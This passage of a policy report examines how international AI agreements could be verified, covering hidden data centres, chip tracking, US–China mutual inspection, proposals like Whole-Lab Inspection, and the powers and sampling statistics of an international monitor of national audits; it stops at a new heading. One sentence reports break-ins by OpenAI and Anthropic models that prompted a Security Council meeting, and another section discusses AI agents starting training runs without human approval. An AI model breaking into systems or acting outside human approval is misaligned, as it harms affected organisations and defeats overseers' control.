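A government might also hide the chips under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) found that power and cooling for 100,000 H100s would be manageable there. Repairs would be much harder. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the work about every three hours, and many common repairs require physical access to the hardware. Teague and colleagues think a rich state could manage this with a lot of spare equipment but would more likely build underground or disguise the site as a factory.

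Satellites would probably miss the heat from a working underwater site unless the water was shallow and calm. They would have a better chance of spotting its construction, which requires large pressure vessels and specialised cable-laying ships. Only about 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cables, and commercial ships carry transponders that others can track. Governments looking for secret data centres should therefore start watching well before the chips are switched on.

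### Employees, informants and new hardware

Baker and colleagues identify six largely independent layers of verification. Three depend on technology: security features inside AI chips, devices that sample the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They treat satellite images and inspections of suspicious sites only as supplements, because a determined state could evade them.

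The three layers that depend on people could start soonest. Scher and Thiergart rate human sources, including spies, whistleblowers and interviews by international officials, as highly feasible within a year. A large AI project involves many people who might talk. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to its first Gemini models. These lists may not include the people who built and maintained the data centres.

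It is much less clear how well these methods would work against a government. It could choose a small, loyal team and watch its members closely, and Baker and colleagues expect automation to reduce the number of people a project needs. For well over a decade, the Soviet Union hid the full extent of a programme that had dozens of facilities. Baker and colleagues recommend that verifiers regularly meet employees in person, so that a potential whistleblower does not have to raise suspicion by arranging a meeting. But verifiers could only meet employees of organisations they already know about.

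Intelligence agencies can look for hidden breaches without the suspected state's cooperation. According to Baker and colleagues, the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. Such tips come from governments with their own interests, so an international body would need the right to visit the site and check them.

The technical layers will take longer. Most of the devices would monitor data centres that verifiers already know about, so they could help find a hidden one only indirectly, for example by checking whether declared chips have moved. A more direct option is a chip that stops working unless it regularly receives permission, which would make a hidden cluster useless. The table gives published estimates of readiness, mostly from 2025.

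| Method | What it could reveal or prevent | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers, interviews and spies | Secret projects of any size | A small, loyal team may keep the secret | Under a year (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Satellite images | Unconcealed sites above about 10 megawatts | Underground or disguised sites | Available now (*How to Catch a GPU*) |
| Tracking new chips from the factory | Diversion of chips to hidden sites | Chips already sold | Technically feasible now (*How to Catch a GPU*) |
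| Devices attached to data-centre equipment | Undeclared work at known sites | Cannot search for unknown sites | Possibly several months of focused work (Harack and colleagues) |
| New security features inside chips | Use of chips without permission | Existing chips lack them | Several years (Harack and colleagues) |

The estimate of several months is for designing, building and installing the devices under favourable conditions. Harack and colleagues are more cautious about a complete system. In 2025 they judged that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could do so after five years of serious effort, and perhaps sooner. Baker and colleagues warn that states could probably get round both the devices and the chip features until researchers make substantial progress. They also estimate that replacing 4 million insecure H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

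## Would mutual inspection by the United States and China be enough?

A government might hide a breach by its own developers, but it usually wants to know about breaches by a rival's developers. The United States and China host most of the leading AI developers, so each could send inspectors to the other's companies instead of relying on the other's auditors. The two governments have no such arrangement, but there are detailed proposals for one, and the United States and the Soviet Union had a similar arrangement for missiles.

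### Who inspects under arms control treaties

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, used a database from Uppsala University to see whom states have trusted to inspect. The database covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. Bilateral treaties used the parties' own inspectors 95 per cent of the time and inspectors from an international institution 4.9 per cent of the time. Multilateral treaties used inspectors from an international institution 47.4 per cent of the time.

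Andersson Sundén and colleagues explain the difference mainly by the number of parties. Two states form one pair, but ten form 45 and 193 form 18,528, so mutual inspection soon becomes impossible to organise. A neutral secretariat avoids this problem, and governments find it harder to dismiss its findings as politically motivated.

An agreement under which American and Chinese inspectors visited each other's companies would therefore follow normal practice for two rivals. The data are much weaker evidence on whether it would work, because they record which inspectors a treaty provided for but not what those inspectors found or missed. A plan that never took effect, such as the US–Russian Bilateral Destruction Agreement, could count the same as one that ran for years. The database also holds three mechanisms per treaty on average, so a few long US–Soviet treaties may account for much of the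 bilateral figure. Finally, governments choose an arrangement to suit the problem, so if mutual inspection has a good record, that may be because rivals agreed to it only where cheating was easy to spot.

The data include ten clauses in which states promised not to interfere with each other's satellites and other national means of monitoring, and seven in which they promised not to conceal what those systems are meant to detect. All 17 were in bilateral treaties. A similar clause in a US–China agreement on AI could forbid both countries from disguising data centres or hiding their cooling equipment. This would make it easier to detect undeclared sites, which inspectors inside known companies are badly placed to find.

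### Thirteen years at the factory gate

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. As Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount, thirty American inspectors then lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for thirteen years to check that it shipped no banned SS-20 missiles. Soviet inspectors did the same at a Hercules plant in Utah.

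Votkinsk needed permanent inspectors because it still assembled the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed, and one stage of the SS-25 looked much like a stage of the SS-20. The treaty let the inspectors examine vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile as they left the plant. It gave them no general right to walk around the assembly halls, and they didn't need one, because compliance didn't depend on how Soviet engineers built the missiles.

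An AI developer can send its most important product out of the building through a cable. Inspectors at the gate of a data centre could usefully count the chips going in, but they would learn almost nothing about what the chips were doing. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so inspectors would have to judge whether a capability was dangerous. The missile inspectors only had to recognise a forbidden object. Votkinsk shows that rivals can tolerate each other's inspectors for many years, but it is a weak precedent for letting those inspectors read a company's files.

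### Inspectors inside the companies

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes a form of mutual inspection it calls Whole-Lab Inspection. Inspectors from the United States and China would work inside each other's leading AI companies, alongside laboratory and data centre staff. They could question employees, examine the hardware, and read the company's internal messages, work logs, code and records of computing use. The proposal compares their access to that of a company's head of information security, except that they could not change anything or operate the systems.

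The inspectors would enforce a slowdown in AI development, paying particular attention to AI systems that do AI research on their own. Suppose the two governments agreed that no AI agent could start a training run without human approval. An inspector could find the jobs using the most computing power and look up who or what had started them. If the log showed an engineer's name, the inspector could read that engineer's messages from the same day and ask about the decision. AI systems could search the rest of the records and flag suspicious cases for people to review.

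Inspectors could also check whether developers follow limits on post-training, the stage in which they improve a model's skills after its main training run. Inspectors would measure the model's abilities before and after this stage, and check which skills the training material was meant to improve. The governments could then allow training for medicine, for example, while restricting other subjects.

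AI Frontiers argues that none of this needs new technology, because the companies already monitor themselves closely. Most, it says, record employees' screens and keystrokes, and they keep logs of experiments to track their computing costs. Giving inspectors access could be as simple as issuing read-only accounts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable today, although it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals for controlling AI facilities. Seven rely on on-site inspectors, while only four use cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model.

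The proposal offers almost no protection for commercial secrets, on the grounds that they are already leaking. Employees move between companies and publish research, hackers can break into networks, and foreign governments can bribe or threaten staff. On this view, a country that raced ahead would soon lose its discoveries to its rival anyway, so open inspection would do it little harm.

That is the weakest part of the case. A spy has to steal documents one at a time, may misunderstand them and may get caught, whereas an inspector with a read-only account could search everything and ask the engineers to explain it. The country with the better models would also give away more than it received. AI Frontiers also suggests that if one side withdrew, the other could still slow it down by sabotaging its chip supply or training runs, but both governments would notice that a former inspector would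 know exactly which systems to attack.

Staffing would also be difficult. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at leading AI companies. A government could borrow engineers from its own companies, but then an employee of one developer would be reading a competitor's code.

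AI Frontiers relies on counting chips to cover projects outside the inspected companies, but this method is least reliable for chips already sold. The count would also have to include chips in military laboratories.

### Oversight, proof and infrastructure

Twelve authors, including American, Chinese and European researchers, published a more cautious study on 24 November 2026. Shih and colleagues discuss three approaches to checking a claim about AI, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. They treat the approaches as complementary and caution that some mechanisms are more developed than others. The mechanisms would need more research, testing, and discussions with officials and industry before governments could use them.

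Whole-Lab Inspection is a clear example of oversight because it depends on people examining an organisation. It is also the approach closest to usable.

Proof would let a developer demonstrate one specific fact without opening its files. Dong writes that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing anything about a model's weights or data. Doing this for a whole data centre is much harder. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the hardware firm Amodo, suggests that governments might want proof, for example, that a group of chips is only running finished models and not training new ones. Amodo is building a pilot system that uses recomputation, in which devices record the data passing through the network and a verifier later repeats some of the computation to see whether the results match. The pilot covers one rack, but a large training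 run can use tens of thousands of chips.

Amodo stands to gain if governments buy such equipment, so independent tests matter. Amodo reports that another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test bed where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification devices. That team controls the test plan and publishes the failures too.

Infrastructure-based checks would use the chips, data centres and networks themselves. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a way to check a chip's location by measuring how long the chip takes to answer a trusted server. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. Export officials do not use this method yet, but they could introduce it with existing technology. It could show that a chip was still near Shanghai, but not what the chip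 was computing.

| Approach | Example | Readiness | What the other side could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Inspectors inside an AI company | Usable now, but labour-intensive | Almost anything in the company's records |
| Proof | Repeating a sample of a data centre's computation | Pilot on one rack of chips | Ideally, only whether the claim is true |
| Infrastructure | Timing a chip's answers to check its location | Not yet in use, but possible with existing technology | Roughly where the chip is |

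The method the two governments could use soonest would also reveal the most. They could not yet rely on the one that might reveal very little about a training run, because it is still experimental. If they wanted an agreement in the next year or two, they would probably have to accept some intrusive inspection and limit it to a few narrow questions.

### Three inspections or seven

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar choice over nuclear testing. In early 1963 they were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, but seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. According to an article in War on the Rocks, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, while the United States asked for seven. Each inspection would provide some assurance but also an opportunity to spy.

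Suppose 20 suspicious tremors occurred in a year and one was a secret test. If inspectors chose sites at random, three visits would give them a 15 per cent chance of reaching the right place, and seven would give them 35 per cent. With two secret tests, the chances of reaching at least one would be about 28 and 59 per cent. No seismologist could say which of these figures was high enough, because that depended on how much uncertainty each government would accept and how many foreign inspectors it would admit.

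The two sides disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty, as well as the number of inspections. The treaty they signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspectors.

War on the Rocks applies the problem to an agreement much like the two-state example at the start. The United States and China would have to declare every training run above a set amount of computation and let each other monitor the declared runs. They could go on building more capable models, but neither would be taken by surprise. To check for secret runs above the limit, a monitor might ask how many chips a site had, how they were connected, how busy they were and what data passed between them. The answers would also show how quickly the country could assemble computing power in a crisis, where its bottlenecks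 were and which sites did military work.

Even modest reports can reveal sensitive information as they accumulate. Suppose a company had to report every week how many hours its chips had spent on training. A rival would learn little from one figure, but after a year it could see when the company started its largest runs and how long they lasted. With satellite images and job advertisements, it might also guess when the next model was due. It could also store the figures and analyse them again later with better AI. A weekly "yes" or "no" on whether the company had stayed within the limit would be much safer, but the rival would have to trust whoever worked out the answer.

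The War on the Rocks article argues that these problems make each other worse. More access exposes more secrets, so governments restrict it. The restrictions leave doubts, and opponents of the agreement at home use the doubts to demand more access. The article suggests "filterability", which means designing the checks so that evidence of compliance is separate from everything else. The inspected country should be able to confirm what the inspectors collected, what they kept and whom they told. The article says that whether this can work for advanced AI against a hostile state is conjecture.

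By that standard, the arrangement at Votkinsk was good, because an inspector who examined a truck learned little else about the factory. Whole-Lab Inspection would do badly, because it lets inspectors read widely. Inspectors would still remember what they had read, but the proposal would be easier to accept if they worked on computers that stayed in the company's building, could take out only an agreed report, and left a record of every file they opened.

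All this assumes that both governments want an agreement, and technical improvements cannot make them want one. War on the Rocks acknowledges that a country expecting a decisive and lasting lead would have little reason to give its rival early warning.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

Official talks between the two governments are still far from an agreement on inspection. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, they first held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but those talks did not continue after the change of US administration. When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, China announced a new AI dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but the United States at first issued no matching statement.

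The plan became firmer in September. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed trade and AI for about eight hours in New York. The American side proposed that the countries notify each other of incidents such as security threats, according to Gulf News' *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*. Days later, at a summit in Washington, the presidents agreed to set up a channel for such incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, but analysts in the article thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

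On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

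The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. During the same trip, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The two governments scheduled the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

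The announcements leading up to that round commit the two countries to talk and to warn each other, but don't give either one a right to see anything. The two countries also haven't agreed on a rule for inspectors to check. Gilad Abiri's Caixin commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) suggests that they next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system, which would be a natural place to start.

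Asia Society calls another obstacle the "expertise-authority gap". In both countries, the officials who know most about testing AI models have little power, and the powerful agencies know less about it. CAISI, for example, can test a model but cannot block its release. If inspectors reported a problem, it is unclear which office in either government could both judge the report and order a company to act.

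Asia Society thinks nuclear, biological and similar risks may be the easiest subject to start with, since neither government wants dangerous knowledge to reach third parties. The US Department of Energy has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024, so at least one side has relevant experience. Cyberattacks would be harder to discuss because each country regards the other's hackers as a threat.

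### The other countries involved

If the United States and China let each other's inspectors in, each could check whether the other's known companies had declared their large training runs, tested the right models and kept to agreed limits. Each would reach its own conclusion and could leave the agreement if it was not satisfied. Mutual inspection might well be enough for an agreement between the two countries, provided that inspectors also accounted for nearly all of both countries' chips.

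Many of the advanced chips that China uses are in other countries. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented data centres abroad and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips. American inspectors could therefore visit every data centre in China and still miss a Chinese training run in another country, such as Malaysia.

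In November the US government tried to close this route. Its new rule requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The forecast may be too high as a result. The rule also gives Washington, but not Beijing, more information about chips in those countries. Beijing would presumably want to know what the exempt American companies were doing there.

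Access to company records would help, because a company's logs should cover its work abroad as well as at home. But they would not cover a locally owned data centre abroad that rented chips to an undeclared customer. Neither the United States nor China could send inspectors there without the host government's consent. War on the Rocks makes the same point about its two-country example, which in practice would depend on other states that host chips and cloud services. A bilateral agreement would also place no duties on developers elsewhere, such as Mistral in France.

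Host states would therefore have to do some of the work, and they could reasonably ask for information in return. At a minimum, they would need to know:

- the exact rule and limit that the two powers were checking, and any later change to either
- which data centres on the host's territory the agreement covered, and which customers used them for declared training runs
- what the inspectors examined, what they could not examine, and how confident they were in each conclusion
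- any suspected breach that involved the host's data centres, and any incident that could harm people or computer systems there

None of this requires model weights or training methods, so the two powers could share it without giving away their most valuable secrets, though they might still prefer not to. Inspectors from rival countries have good reason to expose cheating by the other side, but their governments may have reasons to settle a breach quietly, for instance to protect a trade deal. If the United States and China jointly announced that they were satisfied, the government of Malaysia or Brazil could not tell whether the inspectors had found nothing or the two governments had agreed to overlook what they found.

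## What powers and tests would an international monitor of national AI audits need?

Malaysia or Brazil would have more reason to trust a joint American and Chinese statement if an international monitor had checked the inspectors' work and was free to criticise it. They would also have more reason to trust national audits, whose evidence might otherwise never leave the country. Member states would have to decide what the monitor may do and what tests an audit system must pass before the monitor relies on it.

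### Five powers, from weakest to strongest

Suppose a national auditor reports that a new model stayed below the agreed threshold for help with biological weapons. A monitor with only the weakest power, the right to receive reports, could check that the report arrived on time, covered everything required and agreed with other records, such as the chip supplier's figures for how much computing power the developer bought. It could not tell whether the auditor had run the tests, or had run them properly.

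A monitor with the power to observe audits would send staff to watch the auditor run the tests. They would see only the tests run on the days they attended, and auditors who know that foreigners are watching will probably be more careful than usual. Observation also takes nearly as many people as inspection, as the IAEA found at Euratom's plants.

A monitor that can repeat a sample of audits avoids much of this. It can choose the sample after the auditors have finished, so they would have to carry out every audit as if it might be repeated. Besides the model and the logs, the monitor would need somewhere to rerun the tests. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that rival states have verified together and that can run computations without exposing private data. The monitor might be able to test a model there without holding its weights.

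The next power is to visit sites on suspicion, including sites the state has not declared. Without it, the monitor can examine only audits of developers that somebody has already identified. The final power is to send its own staff to developers on a regular schedule, whether or not anybody suspects a breach. A monitor that does this is an international inspectorate, and the national audits save it little work.

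A monitor of national audits would need at least the power to repeat audits and the power to visit sites on suspicion, because a stronger power does not always make up for a missing weaker one. A monitor that could visit suspicious buildings but not repeat audits might find a hidden data centre and still miss a careless audit of a well-known company. The monitor would also need the right to begin routine inspections if the national system failed.

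### What speakers proposed at the Security Council

Governments are a long way from granting these powers. The UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI on 23 September 2026, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France convened the meeting, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, writes in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) that he did so because of that summer's break-ins by OpenAI and Anthropic models. He calls the meeting the first stage of an international effort to regulate AI that will take time but is irreversible.

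Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) lists the speakers' proposals. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, and a fast system for reporting and classifying incidents. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face suggested making companies share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an AI agent did. Dario Amodei of Anthropic went furthest towards verification, proposing systems that would let states assess advanced models and verify each other's commitments. He also proposed common testing standards and a notification system for serious incidents.

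Most of this would require only the weakest power, the power to receive reports. Agent traces would be the most useful reports because they would let a monitor examine what a model did instead of reading a company's summary. Bengio also wanted governments to license advanced AI, according to *Yoshua Bengio urges UN Security Council to license frontier AI* (Stanciuc, 2026). Licensing would give national regulators more power but would not by itself let anyone outside the country check their work.

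A day earlier, 20 countries, including Canada, Germany, South Africa and Turkey, had issued a joint statement at the General Assembly. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that they want UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. "Enable verification" could mean anything from collecting reports to inspecting companies, which may be why 20 governments could agree on it.

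The United States opposed a global regulatory body. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that bodies like it should share best practices "to build domestic capacity", according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Russia's representative also wanted each state to decide on its own controls, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

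The American position is quite favourable to national audits, which are a form of domestic capacity, but an international monitor would be harder for Washington to accept. It might tolerate a body that collected reports and compared methods, but one that could repeat American audits would look much more like the "global governance" that Kratsios warned against.

### Four institutions compared

An international network of national AI institutes already exists. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) lists 11 members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU's AI Office, but not China. Members can exchange methods and test models together. For example, Australia's agreement with Anthropic provides for joint evaluations with the American, British and Japanese institutes, according to the Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust*.

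All of this depends on consent. Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the British institute in September 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Australia's institute has a budget of A$29.9 million over four years and no explicit role in verification.

Belfield would build an International AI Agency on top of this network in five phases:

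1. National institutes evaluate the newest models.
2. They set up secure ways to share data and test together.
3. Governments turn the institutes' best practice into common standards at AI summits.
4. The agency compares what companies publish with the rules and with independent findings, and tries out remote monitoring of chips.
5. It begins trial audits and inspections of the largest data centres.

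The agency would examine companies and data centres, whereas jurisdictional certification examines a country's regulatory system. Belfield describes these as two ends of a spectrum. A monitor of national audits would fall between them, since it would judge national auditors by re-examining particular models. The phases make the plan easier to start, but they could take a long time. The IAEA did not have its model agreement on inspections until 13 years after its founding.

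Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose an organisation with three layers. The main layer is a monitoring network that collects data on electricity, chip exports and the use of cloud services, and any data companies volunteer. The second is on-site inspection, routinely at the most important facilities or in response to a request or an anomaly. The third is a right to challenge, which unusual computing activity would trigger automatically. They borrow the network idea from the organisation that monitors for nuclear tests at 337 facilities worldwide. In their data on arms control treaties, international inspectors used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other.

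The strongest powers appear in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to stop the development of AI far more capable than humans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. The treaty's technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if it saw worrying behaviour.

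| Institution | Receive reports | Observe audits | Repeat a sample | Visit on suspicion | Inspect routinely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of national institutes | If members choose | Joint tests, by consent | Joint tests, by consent | No | No |
| International AI Agency | Yes | Not specified | Random checks of chips, in the last phase | Not specified | On trial, in the last phase |
| Uppsala organisation | Yes, continuously | Not specified | Not specified | Yes, automatically | Yes, at the most important sites |
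| MIRI treaty | Yes, before training starts | Inspectors accompany national authorities | Can request copies of models | Yes, if the council agrees | Yes |

These institutions are designed mainly to watch developers rather than to repeat other people's audits. A monitor of national audits would therefore need rules that none of them has written in full.

### Seven tests for relying on a national audit

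The chemical weapons clause sets three tests for a bilateral agreement. Its rules must be consistent with the convention's, it must give sufficient assurance, and the parties must keep the OPCW fully informed. All three tests apply to AI with some changes. AI needs four more because its developers are harder to find than chemical weapons depots, its auditors may answer to the government under suspicion, and its models change after an audit. The table suggests what a state would have to show and who would judge it.

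| Test | Evidence that would satisfy it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent audit rules | National rules that cover the same models, dangers and stages of development, with thresholds at least as strict | Member states, after advice from the monitor's lawyers and engineers |
| Demonstrated assurance | A year of parallel audits, and a good score on practice audits with planted faults | Member states, using results that the monitor has published to them |
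| Full information | Complete files for every audit, including failed and abandoned tests | The monitor's staff |
| Complete declarations | Chip registers that match sales and electricity records, with few chips missing | The monitor's staff, using tips from member states |
| Auditor independence | Legal protection for the auditor's budget, staff and access, and a right to send files directly to the monitor | A panel from countries without leading AI developers |
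| Review after major changes | A log of every change to a model, with a new audit for each large one | The national auditor, but the monitor can overrule it |
| Return to international inspection | A published list of triggers, with entry rights and trained inspectors already in place | Nobody at first: it happens automatically unless a large majority of members stops it |

Equivalent rules need not be identical. One country might test models on 200 biology tasks and another on 150. But if American auditors tested only for hacking and Chinese auditors only for forbidden content, the two systems would fail a test of equivalence, however well each worked.

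Demonstrated assurance should mean that the auditors have done the work, so member states should not approve a system before its audits have begun. There would also have to be many practice audits. If the pass mark is 80 per cent of planted faults, a mediocre auditor who finds 60 per cent on average has a 17 per cent chance of passing by luck when there are ten faults, and a chance below 1 per cent when there are 40.

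A state can give a monitor full information without handing over copies of everything. Under the MIRI treaty, developers must show the technical body their training code and data before a large run. Its staff can read this material on site under supervision, while the system logs what they open, and inspectors may not take away any storage device. A monitor could read audit files the same way. It should see the originals, because METR's experience with Anthropic suggests that a redacted version can leave a reader too optimistic.

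The MIRI treaty sets a very low limit for declarations. States would have to declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would have 120 days to submit a register with each cluster's location and, where available, the chips' serial numbers. They would then update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips. An agreement covering only the largest training runs could set a much higher limit but use the same kind of register.

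The Lowy Institute argues that a verifier from a country with leading AI developers might not be independent, because it might go easy on them or use an inspection to learn a rival's methods. It says Australia has neither motive, but concedes that Australia's alliance with the United States would prevent China from seeing it as neutral. A panel from several such countries, with different allies, would be harder to dismiss. It could first check whether the national auditor had ever published a finding that embarrassed its own government.

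Defining a major change is mostly a technical matter. The MIRI treaty sets the limit for further training of an existing model at a tenth of the limit for a new one. But a new tool, such as one for ordering laboratory supplies, can make a model more dangerous without any further training. The auditor could run a short, fixed set of tests after every change and repeat the full audit if the results moved by more than an agreed amount.

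The state under review should not vote on its own case. Approval should also expire, perhaps after two years.

### How many audits should the monitor repeat?

Suppose a state carries out 12 audits a year, two of them defective, and that repeating a defective audit always exposes the defect. The monitor repeats three audits chosen at random. The chance that all three are sound is 10/12 × 9/11 × 8/10, or about 0.55, so the monitor catches at least one defective audit with probability 0.45. If it repeats six, the probability rises to 0.77.

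A repeat will sometimes miss a defect. If each repeat exposes a defect only 80 per cent of the time, the probabilities fall to 0.37 and 0.65. The chance of detection grows over time. With perfect repeats and two defective audits every year, a monitor that repeated three audits a year would have a 0.84 chance of catching at least one defective audit within three years, but by then the models concerned would be long out of date.

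Belfield thinks random checks would probably be enough to show whether chips have gone missing, because a large training run needs so many of them. If a country had diverted 1 per cent of the chips on its register, checking 300 at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. Audits are much harder to sample because there are so few of them. If two of 12 audits were defective, the monitor would have to repeat 11 to be certain of catching at least one.

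The cost depends on how thorough the repeats are. Brundage and colleagues estimated that a moderately thorough audit would cost $1 million or more. If a repeat costs half that, because the first auditor has already collected the material, the figures look like this:

| Audits repeated | Cost a year | Chance of catching at least one defective audit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $1.5 million | 0.45 |
| 6 | $3 million | 0.77 |
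| 9 | $4.5 million | 0.95 |

The second $1.5 million adds 32 percentage points and the third adds 18. These are small sums for governments, so six repeats seems a reasonable minimum for a country with leading developers. The source of the money also matters. Under the MIRI treaty, the members of its executive council, initially the United States and China, would fund the regular budget. A monitor funded this way would depend on the two countries whose audits mattered most.

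The monitor could improve its chance of catching a defective audit by deliberately choosing some of the audits it repeats. Suppose four of the 12 audits concern the most capable models, and the monitor repeats two of those and one of the other eight. If both defective audits are among the four, the chance of catching at least one is 0.83, compared with 0.45 for a random choice. If both are among the other eight, the chance is 0.25. Targeting helps only if the monitor guesses correctly where the problems are, and a dishonest government would try to predict the monitor's choices. Keeping part of the sample random means that any audit could be repeated.

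### What happens after a failed repeat?

Because a model's answers vary, a sound audit will sometimes fail a repeat by chance. If that happened 5 per cent of the time, a monitor that repeated six sound audits a year would get at least one false alarm in about one year in four. The monitor should therefore give the national auditor perhaps two weeks to explain why the results differ.

Chance cannot explain some failures, such as when the auditor tested the wrong model, lost the logs or left out bad results. In these cases, the monitor should tell member states that they can no longer rely on that audit, and a different team should audit the model again. The monitor would also have to look at the rest of the year's audits. In the example, if it repeated three audits and found one defective, another defective audit would remain among the other nine. Repeating three more would have only a one-in-three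 chance of finding it, so the monitor should read all nine files before deciding which audits to repeat.

After a second serious failure within a year, international inspectors should take over from the national auditors. The same should happen after a single case of deliberate falsification, a refusal to hand over files or the discovery of a large undeclared data centre. The handover could be limited to what went wrong. If the auditors were good at testing for cyberattacks but careless about biology, international inspectors could take over only the biological tests. Member states would probably be more willing to allow a limited handover. To get its own auditors back, the state would have to pass the test of demonstrated assurance again.

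### Finding and keeping the inspectors

A monitor that paid the usual salaries of international inspectors would struggle to hire senior AI engineers. It could also struggle to keep them. The OPCW limits its staff to seven years of service, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues say already drives away experienced people. They warn that an AI organisation should learn from this, but do not say how it should staff itself.

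Relying on national audits would make the problem smaller. If each repeat took five people two months, six repeats a year would need only five people. At $1 million each, they would cost $5 million a year, compared with $650,000 for five people at the top of the current pay range for inspectors. The difference is affordable, although governments may dislike paying an international official several times as much as their own ministers.

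The reserve would cost more. If a full audit took the same five people four months, taking over all 12 would require 20 full-time staff, 15 more than the monitor would normally use. National institutes in other countries could keep some of their own staff on call, after joint training. Belfield suggests that institutes could specialise, for example in biological risks or the internal workings of models. The monitor could then borrow the right experts for each case, as long as it never sent them to audit companies from their own country.

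### Keeping the rules up to date

The inspection rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention have changed little since 1997, because chemical weapons have not changed much. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change substantially every six to 24 months. Scher and colleagues cite research finding that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued, a model that took 10²⁷ operations to train when an agreement began could be matched three years later by one that took about 4 × 10²⁵. A compute threshold that took three years to revise would miss the newer model.

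Under the MIRI treaty, the head of the technical body could change the thresholds immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council approved it, and any member of the council could veto it. This allows quick changes but doesn't resolve disagreements, since the country that gained most from the old limit could wait a month for the change to lapse. A stronger rule would keep the change in force unless a majority of members voted against it. The agreement would also need rules for training runs already under way, because otherwise a run that a company had started legally could suddenly be forbidden.

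Audit methods could change more easily than thresholds. Belfield notes that if the national institutes agree on the best way to run an evaluation and then adopt it at home, that method in effect becomes a standard without a treaty amendment.

### When nobody dares to ask for an inspection

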